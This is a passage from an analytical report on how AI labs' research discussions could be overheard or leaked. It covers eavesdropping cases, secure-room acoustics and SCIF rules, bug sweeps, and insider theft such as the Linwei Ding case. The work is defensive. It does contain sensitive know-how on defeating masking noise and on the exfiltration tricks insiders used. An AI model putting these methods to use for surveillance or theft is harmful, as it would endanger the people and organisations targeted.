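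The transcripts would contain many mistakes. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) reports that on recordings of meetings, Whisper got about one word in six wrong when each speaker wore a microphone, and about one in three when a single microphone picked up the whole room. A hidden device would probably do no better than the single microphone. Koenecke and colleagues found in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that about 1% of the transcripts they examined contained phrases nobody had said. Later systems are better, but they are still most likely to get unusual words wrong, such as the name of an internal method or a number with several zeros after the decimal point. Even with these mistakes, the transcripts can be used to find the right ten minutes of a recording, which a person can then listen to.

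Cheap processing also makes old recordings more useful. After a competitor releases a product, a listener can search recordings from months earlier for what its developers said about it, even if the listener missed the importance of those discussions at the time. The discussions may reveal how the product works.

Transcribing recordings used to need a large staff, but one person with a good computer can now do it. This helps states somewhat, but it helps industrial spies and dishonest employees more, because they never had transcription staff. Getting a microphone into the right place and keeping it there is still difficult.

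### Governments, companies and one AI lab

Nearly all the well-documented bugs were in government buildings, and people are still finding devices there. Eichler (2026) reported in *Hidden camera found in MHCLG building* that a camera had been found behind a ceiling panel in the London building that houses the Home Office and the housing ministry. Nobody had publicly identified who installed it.

Evidence about companies is thinner. The case people cite most is Nortel, a Canadian telecoms manufacturer that collapsed in 2009. In 2013 the *Ottawa Citizen* reported that workers preparing Nortel's former campus for Canada's defence department had found listening devices. *Canada's new defense HQ bugged* (2013) noted that it was unclear whether the devices were new or left over from spying on Nortel. Infosecurity Magazine's *Was Nortel's Ottawa Campus bugged?* quotes the defence minister's spokeswoman,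 who said that security officials "have not discovered any bugs or listening devices". *Department of National Defence's new $1-billion facility falls short on security* (2016) mentioned in passing that the site had needed clearing of devices that corporate spies had planted in Nortel's time. The denial and the 2016 report contradict each other unless one of them was very carefully worded. No one has published a photograph or an inspection report that would settle the matter, so Nortel is a poor basis for an argument about AI labs.

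In 2020 Business Insider reported that someone had secretly recorded nearly 50 hours of Volkswagen's internal meetings about a dispute with a supplier. Volkswagen confirmed the leak and came to suspect one of its own employees. The person who recorded the meetings had access to them and didn't need to break in.

When someone finds a device, its owner is often hard to identify. In 2026 Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, filed a criminal complaint after a routine sweep found a spying device in his home office near Geneva. According to IBTimes UK's *World Economic Forum Founder Claims Spy Device Was Planted In His Home*, early assessments suggested someone had installed it within the previous three years. His spokesperson drew no conclusion about who was responsible.

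Travelling executives are often warned about bugged hotel rooms, but the best-known public claims are hard to check. American press reports in 1991 alleged that French intelligence had put microphones in Air France's first-class seats, which the airline denied. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2014 that French services had for years been breaking into American businessmen's hotel rooms to copy their laptops. Copying a laptop takes minutes and yields files, so a spy already in the room may see little reason to leave a microphone.

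Few companies appear on this list partly because many don't search for bugs routinely, as governments do, and a company that finds one has little to gain from announcing it. Spies may also bug companies less often because breaking into their networks is easier. The public record isn't enough to tell how much each reason contributes, so the small number of proven cases is only weak evidence that bugging companies is rare.

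In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to CBC's *OpenAI engineer arrested, accused of planting listening device inside company's office* (2026). CBC described him as a Saudi national and indicated that OpenAI had used AI to identify him. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (WDBO, 2026) reported that officials say he was trying to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The prosecution would have to prove these accusations, and his nationality doesn't show that he was working for a government. Other labs may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

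If the charge is true, it shows that someone was willing to bug an AI lab. As at Volkswagen, the suspect already had access. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* had earlier reported that the company required fingerprint scans to enter some areas of its offices. Those scans help keep strangers out, but they don't stop an employee who is authorized to enter.

### Where labs are exposed

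Insiders count as OC3, so a lab that wants to hold private conversations in its own offices has to plan for at least that grade, whether or not it worries about foreign governments. An outside intelligence service would need someone to get into the offices, so OC4 is the more realistic assumption for that threat, or OC5 if the service wanted to bug the structure during construction.

Sharing a building makes an attacker's job easier because the landlord's maintenance staff, cleaners and guards, whom the lab didn't hire, may have keys to the lab's floors. Visitors pose a similar but smaller problem. They stay for a few hours, usually with an escort, but a lab that interviews hundreds of candidates and hosts customers every week lets a lot of people sit in its meeting rooms.

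The security of a lab's office abroad depends on the host country. The earlier comparison with embassies applied to countries that a lab fears, but friendly countries can eavesdrop too. Australia led the peacekeeping force that entered Timor-Leste in 1999, yet it later bugged the government there over gas revenue. If a leading AI method is worth as much as an oil field, an ally might well be tempted to bug a lab. However, an ally would suffer more diplomatic damage if caught, and it has less reason to treat the lab as a top priority.

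Hotels in a country whose government is the adversary come closest to an embassy's situation. The host state has access to the hotel's owners, staff and telephone lines, and to the police. In some ways hotels are worse than embassies, because an embassy can search its rooms regularly and post guards, while a hotel guest does not know who has been in the room before. Intelligence services may also learn from bookings where a researcher will stay. In 2013 *Der Spiegel*, using the Snowden documents, reported that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had monitored reservations at more than 350 hotels to learn where foreign diplomats would stay. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that capable services can access devices left in hotel rooms, and that countries often examine travellers' devices at airports under the guise of a security check.

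At conferences the main risk is that people talk too loudly. An amateur at the next table can overhear researchers at dinner without a bug. A private meeting in a hired suite is somewhat harder to overhear, though hotel staff and the organisers' technicians can enter the suite before anyone arrives.

The table gives the lowest grade of attacker that could plausibly collect a useful conversation in each setting. The grades are rough judgements.

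| Setting | Who controls the building | Resemblance to an embassy abroad | Lowest plausible attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own offices, dishonest employee | The lab | Slight | OC3 |
| Lab's own offices, foreign service | The lab, with outside contractors | Slight | OC4 |
| Shared building at home | A landlord | Some, through neighbours and staff | OC4, or OC3 with a bribed worker |
| Office in a friendly country | The lab or a landlord | Some, if the host has a commercial motive | OC4 |
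| Office in an adversary's country | The lab, but the host state can reach its suppliers and police | Nearly complete | OC4 |
| Hotel in an adversary's country | The hotel, which the host state can pressure | Nearly complete, without an embassy's guards | OC4 |
| Conference dinner or bar | Nobody in particular | None | OC1 |

The two rows on an adversary's country show OC4 for a different reason from the others. A foreign service bugging an office in San Francisco would spend much of its OC4 resources on getting in and avoiding the police. At home it could do this routinely, and RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. An OC5 effort there could go as far as the one in Moscow did.

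Labs are most exposed in this way in places such as a hotel in Beijing or a restaurant in Vancouver. A lab can rebuild its own meeting rooms but not these places, so spending on construction can do little to protect conversations there. The only real protection is to avoid discussing research in them.

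## How an acoustically protected room works and where it fails

A lab can protect its own meeting rooms far better than a hotel suite. Builders have long known how to weaken the sound leaving a room until people outside can't understand what is being said. But a room that meets the US government's rules for secret conversations mainly protects against someone listening from the corridor. It protects less against a listener with good equipment, and not at all against a microphone already in the room.

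### How a wall stops sound

Speech is a small, rapid variation in air pressure. It pushes a wall back and forth, and the far side of the wall then moves the air in the next room. Acousticians call the drop in sound power through the wall transmission loss and measure it in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a tenfold drop. A wall with a transmission loss of 45 dB lets through about one part in 32,000 of the sound power that strikes it, and a 50 dB wall lets through one part in 100,000.

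A heavy wall moves less than a light one under the same push, and any wall moves less when the push reverses quickly. For a single solid panel, engineers use an approximation called the mass law:

TL ≈ 20 log₁₀(m × f) − 47

TL is the transmission loss in decibels, m is the panel's mass in kilograms per square metre, and f is the frequency of the sound in hertz. Doubling either the mass or the frequency adds 6 dB. This is why people hear the rumble of a neighbour's voice through a wall but not the words, which depend on higher frequencies.

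A sheet of plasterboard 16 millimetres thick weighs about 10.7 kilograms per square metre. At 500 hertz, near the middle of the range that matters for speech, the formula gives a loss of 28 dB. Reaching 45 dB by weight alone would take about 80 kilograms per square metre, or more than seven sheets, and reaching 50 dB would take about 142 kilograms. Real panels also block less sound than the formula predicts at frequencies where bending waves in the panel travel at the same speed as sound in the air. For this plasterboard, that happens at around 2,500 hertz, a frequency important for recognising consonants.

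Builders avoid most of the weight a solid wall would need by using two separate faces with a gap between them. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive published the 2012 specifications for American secure rooms, and its successor issued version 1.5.1 in July 2021. The basic design in that version, Wall A, has two sheets of plasterboard on the secure side, one on the outer side, and sound-absorbing material in the cavity. The three sheets weigh about 32 kilograms per square metre. A single solid panel of that weight would reduce sound by only 37 dB at 500 hertz, so the cavity has to provide the rest of the reduction. Steel studs connect the two faces and carry some vibration across. The specifications call for thick steel studs, which make the wall harder to break through but are also stiffer, so they probably carry more sound than the light studs in ordinary offices.

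Transmission loss varies with frequency, so the building trade summarizes it in a single number called Sound Transmission Class, or STC. A laboratory mounts a sample of the wall between two isolated rooms, plays noise in one, and measures the loss in 16 frequency bands from 125 to 4,000 hertz. Technicians then raise a standard curve as far as they can without the measurements falling below it by more than 32 dB in total or 8 dB in any one band. The height of the curve at 500 hertz is the wall's STC. Two walls with the same STC can therefore let through different speech frequencies.

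### Doors, ducts and gaps

A finished room usually performs worse than its laboratory rating because sound escapes through its weakest parts. Suppose a 10-square-metre wall has a transmission loss of 45 dB, except for a gap one millimetre high under a metre-wide door. The gap takes up 0.01% of the wall, but nearly all the sound that reaches it goes through. It lets out about three times as much sound as the rest of the wall, reducing the overall loss to about 39 dB.

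The door itself is often the larger problem. If a well-sealed solid door that reduces sound by 30 dB takes up two of the ten square metres, the wall and door together reduce it by about 36.5 dB. Making the rest of the wall infinitely heavy would raise that only to 37 dB. So the specifications require the door and its frame to meet the same acoustic standard as the wall. They also require an automatic closer and recommend a small lobby with two doors, so that one can stay shut while someone uses the other.

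Ventilation ducts can carry speech out of the room. The specifications show a duct bent into a Z and lined with absorbent material, so that sound hits the lining several times on its way out. They also call for steel bars or mesh across most openings larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres), which keep people out but don't block sound.

Pipes carry vibration along their length, and every socket cut into a wall thins it, so builders of secure rooms have to mount cables on the surface of acoustically treated walls, fill spare conduits and seal around ducts. The walls also have to run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling. In ordinary offices, walls often stop at the suspended ceiling, and voices pass over them.

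American officials expect some of this loss. They specify STC 45 for the design of an ordinary secure room, but an inspector can accept a measured Noise Isolation Class (NIC) of 40 in the finished room. NIC is based on the measured drop in sound level between two actual spaces, including the effect of sound that leaks around the wall. The International Building Code, a model code that many American states and cities adopt, makes a similar allowance for walls between flats, with 50 in the laboratory and 45 in the building. So even competent builders probably lose about five points between the laboratory and the finished room, and the examples of the gap and the door suggest that careless ones lose more.

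The officials also warn that manufacturers' claims about ready-made secure rooms "may not be accurate". Governments rarely publish acoustic test results for their own secure rooms, so it is hard to say how often these rooms fall short.

### What the American rules require

The specifications are based on a 2010 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*. It sets the same physical and technical requirements for all American intelligence agencies, partly so that they can use one another's rooms. The specifications define two levels of sound protection.

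Sound Group 3 means STC 45 or better. People outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it, and they cannot make out normal speech with the unaided ear. Sound Group 3 is the minimum for the outer boundary of any secure room where people hold secret conversations.

Sound Group 4 means STC 50 or better, at which even loud singing, brass music or a radio at full volume is faint or inaudible outside the room. It applies to rooms with amplified sound, such as conference centres and video-conference rooms. Most meeting rooms at an AI lab have a screen and loudspeakers for remote colleagues, so Group 4 is the relevant level for many research discussions. The specifications list the same suggested wall designs for Groups 3 and 4, but the assurance that they should be enough covers only Group 3, so a lab that needs Group 4 cannot assume that copying them will work.

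To test the room with instruments, inspectors shut the doors, place a loudspeaker six feet from the wall and four feet off the floor, and check several points along the boundary, including doors and air vents. With official approval, they can also test without instruments by playing a sound or speaking inside while someone listens outside.

A test by ear makes sense because the official chapter on acoustics deals with conversations overheard inadvertently and is "not intended to protect against deliberate technical interception of audio emanations". At least for sound, that statement is a much better guide than Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), a guest article by a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, which calls a properly built secure room "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques". A lab that builds to Sound Group 3 to stop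 a foreign intelligence service would be using the standard for a purpose it excludes.

### How much a listener outside would hear

Normal conversation measures about 60 dB(A) a metre from the speaker. The (A) means the measurement gives more weight to the frequencies people hear best. If the room's boundary reduces the sound by 45 dB, about 15 dB(A) reaches the corridor, which is 15 dB below the background noise of a quiet corridor, around 30 dB(A). Amplified speech at 75 dB(A) reaches the same corridor at 30 dB(A), level with the noise, and an attentive person could probably understand much of it.

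Subtracting an STC rating from a level in dB(A) gives only an approximation. STC describes a fitted curve, and the real drop for a particular voice depends on the voice's mix of frequencies, the size of the wall, and how much the space outside absorbs sound. The figures below could easily be off by several decibels.

| Situation | Speech inside, dB(A) | Reduction, dB | Background outside, dB(A) | Speech relative to background, dB |
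|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting room, rough guess | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Sound Group 3, as designed | 60 | 45 | 30 | −15 |
| Sound Group 3, at the field minimum | 60 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| The same room, with a quieter corridor at night | 60 | 40 | 25 | −5 |
| Sound Group 3, amplified speech | 75 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| Sound Group 4, amplified speech | 75 | 50 | 30 | −5 |
| Sound Group 4, amplified speech, masking noise outside | 75 | 50 | 45 | −20 |

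Bradford Gover and John Bradley of the National Research Council of Canada studied how quiet speech must be, relative to background noise, before nobody can understand it. In *Measures for assessing architectural speech security (privacy) of closed offices and meeting rooms* (2004), they filtered 500 English sentences to imitate different walls, mixed them with background noise, and played them to 19 listeners. They calculated the difference between the speech and noise levels in each frequency band, set a floor of −32 dB so that inaudible bands would not distort the result, and averaged the bands.

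On that scale, half of attentive listeners could just make out at least one word at about −16 dB, detect the rhythm of speech at about −20 dB, and tell that someone was speaking at about −22 dB.

Judging by the levels in the table, normal speech in a room that performs as designed is close to the point where words become unintelligible. Gover and Bradley found that a simple difference in dB(A), like the one in the table, predicts whether people can hear speech much better than whether they can understand it. A wall removes more of the high frequencies, which makes muffled speech harder to follow than its overall level suggests, so the room probably protects speech somewhat better than the −15 dB figure implies. At the field minimum of NIC 40, though, listeners might well catch words, and the table's figures for amplified speech are much less reassuring.

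Five decibels of extra noise in the corridor does as much good as five decibels of extra insulation, so a room that is private at noon may not be private after the ventilation shuts down for the night. Privacy also depends on how loudly people speak. Bradley and Gover later measured speech levels in many real meetings, in ten-second intervals, and proposed describing a room's privacy as the probability that someone outside would understand something. This is a sensible measure for research secrets, since one sentence spoken too loudly may contain the idea.

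### Masking noise and software that removes it

Sound masking uses loudspeakers, or devices that vibrate a surface directly, to add noise where speech might escape. The specifications allow it when construction alone does not achieve Sound Group 3 or 4. Installers place the sources on or near doors, windows, shared walls and ducts. They adjust each one until someone outside can no longer understand the conversation, then fix the volume at that level. The noise source may not contain a radio receiver, and installers have to disable any recording function, because otherwise the device could serve as a bug.

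In the table's last row, raising the noise outside to 45 dB(A) lowers amplified speech from −5 dB to −20 dB relative to the noise. That is about as loud as masking noise in open-plan offices normally gets, so people can work beside it, though not everyone likes it. Noise on the glass also interferes with a laser microphone, which detects speech from a window pane's tiny movements.

Installers set the volume of the masking noise by ear, which is a weakness because a recording can be processed with software before anyone listens to it. Whether software can recover speech that people can't follow is less settled than software sellers or masking installers might suggest.

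The best evidence comes from research on hearing loss. In *An algorithm to improve speech recognition in noise for hearing-impaired listeners*, Healy, Yoho and colleagues (2013) trained a program to separate speech from noise and tested it on sentences not used in training. Several listeners with hearing loss went from understanding almost nothing to more than 70%. Listeners with normal hearing also improved, but less, and the gains were largest where the noise was worst.

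*Restoring speech intelligibility for hearing aid users with deep learning* (Diehl et al., 2023) describes a neural network that removes noise from a single microphone's signal. With it, hearing-aid users understood speech as well as people with normal hearing, but this doesn't show that software can recover speech that a person with good hearing cannot understand.

Developers of such software also usually train and test it on speech that is louder than the noise or only slightly quieter. A well-built secure room leaves speech 15 to 20 dB below the noise, so results for a noisy restaurant are weak evidence of how the software would perform there. A network trained to produce clean speech can produce clear words that nobody said.

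Claude Shannon's formula for the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry information gives a rough idea of what might be recoverable. For speech 15 dB below the noise, over a band 5,000 hertz wide, the limit is about 225 bits a second, while speech carries only about 39. The limit falls below 39 bits a second when speech is about 23 dB below the noise. No real system would come near this limit, because ordinary speech is far from the most efficient way to get information through noise and a wall blocks some of the frequencies. Still, words that a person cannot hear may be recoverable.

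An eavesdropper can also improve the recording. Combining ten microphones that pick up the same speech but unrelated noise can raise the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 10 dB. The specifications allow discs and tapes as sources of masking noise. If the noise comes from a repeating disc, someone with a copy of it, or with a second microphone beside the loudspeaker, can subtract much of it. Several separate generators around the room, each producing fresh random noise, would be harder to defeat.

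The main weakness is that a serious eavesdropper can press a contact microphone to the wall or a pipe, where it picks up vibration in the structure and little of the noise in the air outside. The −15 dB figure is then irrelevant unless the owner is also vibrating that wall or pipe. The American acoustic standard therefore gives the least protection against a capable listener in the next office, who could be a tenant there for years.

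### What changes in an embassy

The published rules set the same levels of sound protection for secure rooms inside the United States and abroad, with Sound Group 3 for ordinary speech and Sound Group 4 for amplified speech. The State Department has its own standards for embassies, and the stricter rule applies where they conflict, so some embassy rooms may exceed these levels. Embassies have also used a separate room within a room, like the box where Shultz had to talk in Moscow. But most of what the specifications add for embassies concerns who builds the room, what materials they use, and whether anyone has hidden something in it.

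They divide overseas posts into three categories by the risk of technical spying. Category I covers vulnerable buildings in places where the threat is high or critical, Category II covers less vulnerable buildings where the threat is high, and Category III covers low and medium threats. The table leaves out Category II, which has the same rules as Category I for materials and the surveillance of workers, but the same rules as Category III for bug sweeps.

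| | Inside the United States | Embassy, Category III | Embassy, Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Group 3, or Group 4 if amplified | The same | The same |
| Steel mesh or plywood inside the wall against break-ins | Only for some rooms | Always | Always |
| Surveillance of workers without security clearance | If an official requires it | From the start of work on the room | From the start of work on the room or on areas next to it |
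| Share of materials that staff may pick at random from general building stock without inspecting each item | No stated limit | 35% | 25% |
| Protection against stray electronic signals | If a specialist recommends it | Part of the building's design | Part of the building's design |
| Bug sweep of a new room | No general requirement | If an official requires it | Required |

Some of these rules look like direct responses to the Moscow chancery, where the Americans had let Soviet factories cast the concrete unsupervised. In an embassy, specially trained technicians with top-secret clearance watch uncleared workers. Materials that nobody can inspect on site normally have to come from American suppliers. They travel under an escort's constant control or in a tamper-evident container. If the escort loses sight of a shipment, the builders may not use it in the room.

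When staff have to buy such materials locally, they choose at random from the shelves of several suppliers, without giving notice or saying what the materials are for. They also avoid returning to the same shop too often. This seems a good rule for a lab to copy, because it costs little and prevents an attacker from knowing which sheet of plasterboard to tamper with.

The other main addition is shielding, a continuous layer of metal foil or steel around the room that blocks radio waves much as a sealed wall blocks sound. Gaps and unfiltered wires weaken it. A bug inside a well-shielded room can't broadcast to a van outside, so the eavesdropper has to send the sound out along a wire or come back for a recording. The device that Bezjian found in the ambassador's study would have been useless in such a room, because the radio beam could not have reached it. Shielding also helps contain stray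 signals from electronic equipment, which the American government works on under the name TEMPEST.

The amount of shielding now required in a new secure room inside the United States is not entirely clear. Under version 1.5.1, specialists decide case by case. *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a 2025 overhaul of ICD 705 that makes shielding part of the basic structure and adds TEMPEST rules. The Security Industry Association article describes a January 2025 memorandum requiring all such facilities in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, but does not mention a new version of the directive.

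INSA's *Building a Secure Tomorrow*, a memo from a trade association to the incoming Trump administration, adds that agencies were already reviewing older rooms against updated requirements they had not clearly explained to companies. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, also reports growing confusion in the industry. The 2021 specifications already contained TEMPEST provisions, so some of what Holland & Knight presents as new is probably stricter enforcement. The firm treats sound insulation as already covered by earlier standards, which suggests that the acoustic figures are still a good basis for a lab's planning. A lab that holds no government secrets can decide about shielding for itself.

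### Microphones and people inside the room

The calculations above are for a listener on the far side of a wall. A phone on the table, a metre from the speaker, picks up the voice at 60 dB(A) against a background of perhaps 30. The speech is 30 dB above the noise, compared with 15 dB below it in the corridor, so the eavesdropper gains 45 dB by having a microphone inside the room. Improving the wall does not reduce what that microphone picks up.

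This is why the rules for secure rooms restrict devices so heavily. The specifications rank a calculator as low risk, a basic voice-only mobile phone as medium, and a smartphone as high, because it can both record and transmit. Inside the United States, an official can let a device in after reducing its risk to low, for instance by physically disabling its microphone. Abroad, nobody may bring in a personal device. If someone takes a device out of the country and leaves it unattended, it can't go back into a secure room. That would also be a good rule for researchers who travel with laptops. Medical devices such as hearing aids go through a separate review.

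Fixed equipment can also carry speech out of the room. Under the specifications, officials must presume that any desk telephone of an unapproved type passes room audio to its cord even when the handset is down, until technicians have checked it. The specifications also generally forbid speakerphones on ordinary telephone lines and require staff to disconnect video-conference cameras when not in use. Public-address loudspeakers are a risk because a loudspeaker can work in reverse as a weak microphone. A one-way announcement system therefore needs an amplifier inside the room that lets audio signals in but not out.

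These rules would be awkward for a lab, since researchers work from laptops and shared screens and often have colleagues joining from home. If one participant joins from a kitchen with the window open, someone outside could overhear the meeting however well the office is insulated.

A phone ban relies on people obeying it, and it doesn't cover devices that someone has already hidden. Bug sweeps are used to find those.

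Searchers use several methods because each one misses something. A radio receiver can find a device that is transmitting, but not one that is only recording or is switched off. A non-linear junction detector can find a bug that is switched off, because it sends out a radio signal and detects the distorted echoes from electronic components. Rusty metal can give a similar echo, and the KGB's builders exploited this weakness by scattering diodes through the Moscow concrete. The carving in the ambassador's study had no such components, so it would probably have given no useful echo. Thermal cameras can show the warmth of a running circuit, and X-rays can show what is inside an object. Searchers also take apart furniture, sockets and ceiling panels by hand, which is slow but finds things that instruments miss.

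A sweep can also find only the devices that are in the room that day. If a lab has its rooms searched every three months, and the searchers never miss anything, a bug planted at a random moment will still run for about six weeks on average. That is a large part of the life of a secret that loses its value within four months. More frequent sweeps and continuous radio monitoring help, but neither does much about a recorder that an employee brings in his pocket each morning and takes home each evening.

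Only government-sponsored teams may sweep American secure rooms. A private lab would have to hire a commercial firm and give the firm's staff unusual freedom to open walls and ceilings in its most sensitive rooms. The lab would depend on their honesty as well as their skill.

Controlling the builders guards against devices hidden inside walls and above ceilings, which would be the hardest to find later. Even for a SCIF inside the United States, officials have to approve a construction security plan before the contract is awarded, and the site security manager has to make periodic inspections. A lab refitting a floor could do much of this without building a SCIF. It could have an employee on site whenever the walls are open, photograph the walls before the plasterboard goes on, and keep the workers from learning which room the research leaders will use.

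The specifications also apply the sound requirement to any room inside a secure facility where a group discusses something its cleared colleagues are not allowed to know. For a lab, this may be the most useful application of acoustic insulation. A dishonest researcher with a pass to the floor could sit next to a meeting room he has no right to enter and listen for months without anyone wondering why he is there. He probably has nothing better than his ears or a phone. A wall built to Sound Group 3 protects well against his ears and fairly well against his phone.

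An acoustically protected room does not stop an employee the lab has invited to the meeting from leaking what is said there. He hears every word, and if the secret is a compact idea, he can memorize it.

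## Insiders and network intrusion as routes to the same knowledge

Instead of bugging a lab's meetings, a foreign intelligence service can recruit someone who attends them or break into the network where staff write about the same work. Both routes have a longer public record at technology companies than hidden microphones do. Soundproofing a meeting room doesn't protect a secret that leaks by either route.

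### Employees who leave with files

The best-documented case at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. The pages described the chips Google designs for AI, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Ding told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

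He did not need much skill. Prosecutors alleged in 2024 that he pasted text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. He also travelled to China to promote his own start-up, Zhisuan, while he still worked at Google. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports the prosecutors' claim that an intern used his badge several times to make it look as if he was in the office. The same trick would put a false entry in a secure room's door log unless someone checked faces.

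Accounts of how much he took differ. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000. The Wire China reports an allegation of 105 trade secrets in over 1,200 documents, totalling more than 14,000 pages. Even the smallest of these amounts is far more than an eavesdropper could expect to overhear. Reading 2,000 pages aloud, at 400 words a page, would take almost 90 hours.

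In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, after the period of copying that the charges covered.

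Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the usual range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too light for what Ding had done. Ding must also pay a fine and over $189,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts it at $25,000. He is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company that worked on missile-detection technology, received a longer sentence of 46 months,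 according to the Department of Justice.

The Ding case is strong evidence that one employee can take a great deal of confidential information. It is weaker evidence about foreign intelligence services, because the court did not find that he was working for one. He was also unusually easy to catch. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official, told The Wire China that Ding had advertised Google's software in China and gone on "a marketing spree". Even so, Google first questioned him about nineteen months after his first upload, and it might never have questioned an employee who kept quiet.

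xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made similar accusations in civil court. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models to his own storage, then renamed files and deleted logs to hide it. xAI said he had sold about $7 million of its shares shortly before. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. In September xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring staff to get at xAI's secrets. It named Li, another engineer who had allegedly sent source code to his own device, and a finance executive who knew how the company built data centres so quickly. OpenAI denied it and called the suit harassment. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI, with permission to amend it, because xAI had described what its former employees did but no misconduct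 by OpenAI.

Also in February 2026, federal prosecutors charged three engineers in California with stealing trade secrets about phone processors from Google and other companies and sending some of them to Iran. Prosecutors allege that one of the three photographed another's work screen the night before the two flew to Iran. Software that detects large file transfers would not detect a photograph, so an insider can take a fairly small, visual secret without using the network.

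A departing employee also takes whatever he remembers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former staff may not realise that something in their heads counts as a company secret. The finance executive in the xAI suit is an example of how hard this is to police, since a person cannot hand back know-how. California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, so an American rival can usually hire the person it wants. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed his account, but labs do pay a few researchers enormous sums. A rival that can hire a researcher legally has little reason to bug her meetings. Chinese and Russian labs have a harder time recruiting openly, so they have more reason to try covert methods.

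### Recruiting, placing and coaxing

Several of the human methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list start with someone who already works at the lab. An intelligence officer can pay, persuade or threaten that person, or begin a romantic relationship with them. The officer may also talk an employee into a small breach of the rules, then use the threat of reporting it as leverage.

Some people will spy for little money. In 2023 American authorities arrested two US Navy sailors for passing information to China, one of whom had taken less than $15,000. A researcher with millions of dollars in company shares is unlikely to sell a training method for that amount, but people also spy for other reasons. Ana Montes, a Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Havana out of political conviction. An intelligence service can also threaten a researcher's relatives, especially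 if they live within its reach.

Placing a candidate takes longer, because a service has to train someone to be a strong applicant and wait for the lab to hire him. It may have trained him years before choosing the lab. Remote hiring makes this easier. In 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. She had kept company laptops running in her Arizona home so that North Korean workers could pose as Americans, and her scheme placed workers at more than 300 US companies. The case proves that false applicants get through ordinary hiring checks. But these workers were mostly there to earn wages for the regime, so it is weak evidence about whether such applicants could reach a lab's best research.

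Intelligence services can also approach a lab under a false identity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention front companies that propose consulting work, investment or an acquisition, and fake academics looking for a research partner. The lab's staff then explain the technology to them in meetings, which acoustic protection does not prevent.

Elicitation does not require recruiting an insider. Someone starts an innocent-looking conversation at a conference, a dinner or an online forum and steers it toward the information they want. Researchers are good targets because they like discussing their work and are often unsure which details are publishable and which are protected. Unlike someone listening through a microphone, a skilled questioner can ask for a missing step. But the questioner learns only what one person is willing to say in a social setting, and colleagues speak more freely in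 a closed meeting.

The experts in the RAND study saw careless talk as a major risk even when no spy prompts it. An employee may say too much in a conference presentation or to a friend at another company. Soundproofing a lab's rooms does not prevent these disclosures because they happen elsewhere.

None of these cases shows a state obtaining an algorithmic insight by recruiting a researcher at a leading AI lab. Much of the worry is based on what states have done to other targets, the most famous of which is also the most like a lab.

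### What a fence did for Los Alamos

During the Second World War the United States designed the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, on a remote plateau in New Mexico. The army fenced and guarded the site, censors read the mail, staff could not travel freely, and no outsider could rent an office next door. This was better protection against outside listeners than any AI lab is likely to build, and no one has ever shown that the Soviet Union had a microphone there. The Soviet Union still obtained details of the bomb's design from people who worked at the site, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

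The Soviet Union got the design anyway. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived in August 1944 as part of a British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's vetting of him. In February 1945, while visiting his sister in Massachusetts, he gave a written account of the work to a courier, Harry Gold. In June he met Gold in Santa Fe, about an hour's drive from the laboratory, and gave him a description and sketch of the plutonium bomb. He gave Gold more information in September.

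At least three Americans at Los Alamos also spied for Moscow, apparently without Fuchs's knowledge. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, volunteered to Soviet representatives while on leave in New York. David Greenglass, an army machinist, gave Gold sketches of moulds for the bomb's explosive charges and received $500. Gold also offered Fuchs money, but he refused it. Historians identified Oscar Seborer, a technician, only in 2019. A rule barring foreigners from the site would have stopped only Fuchs.

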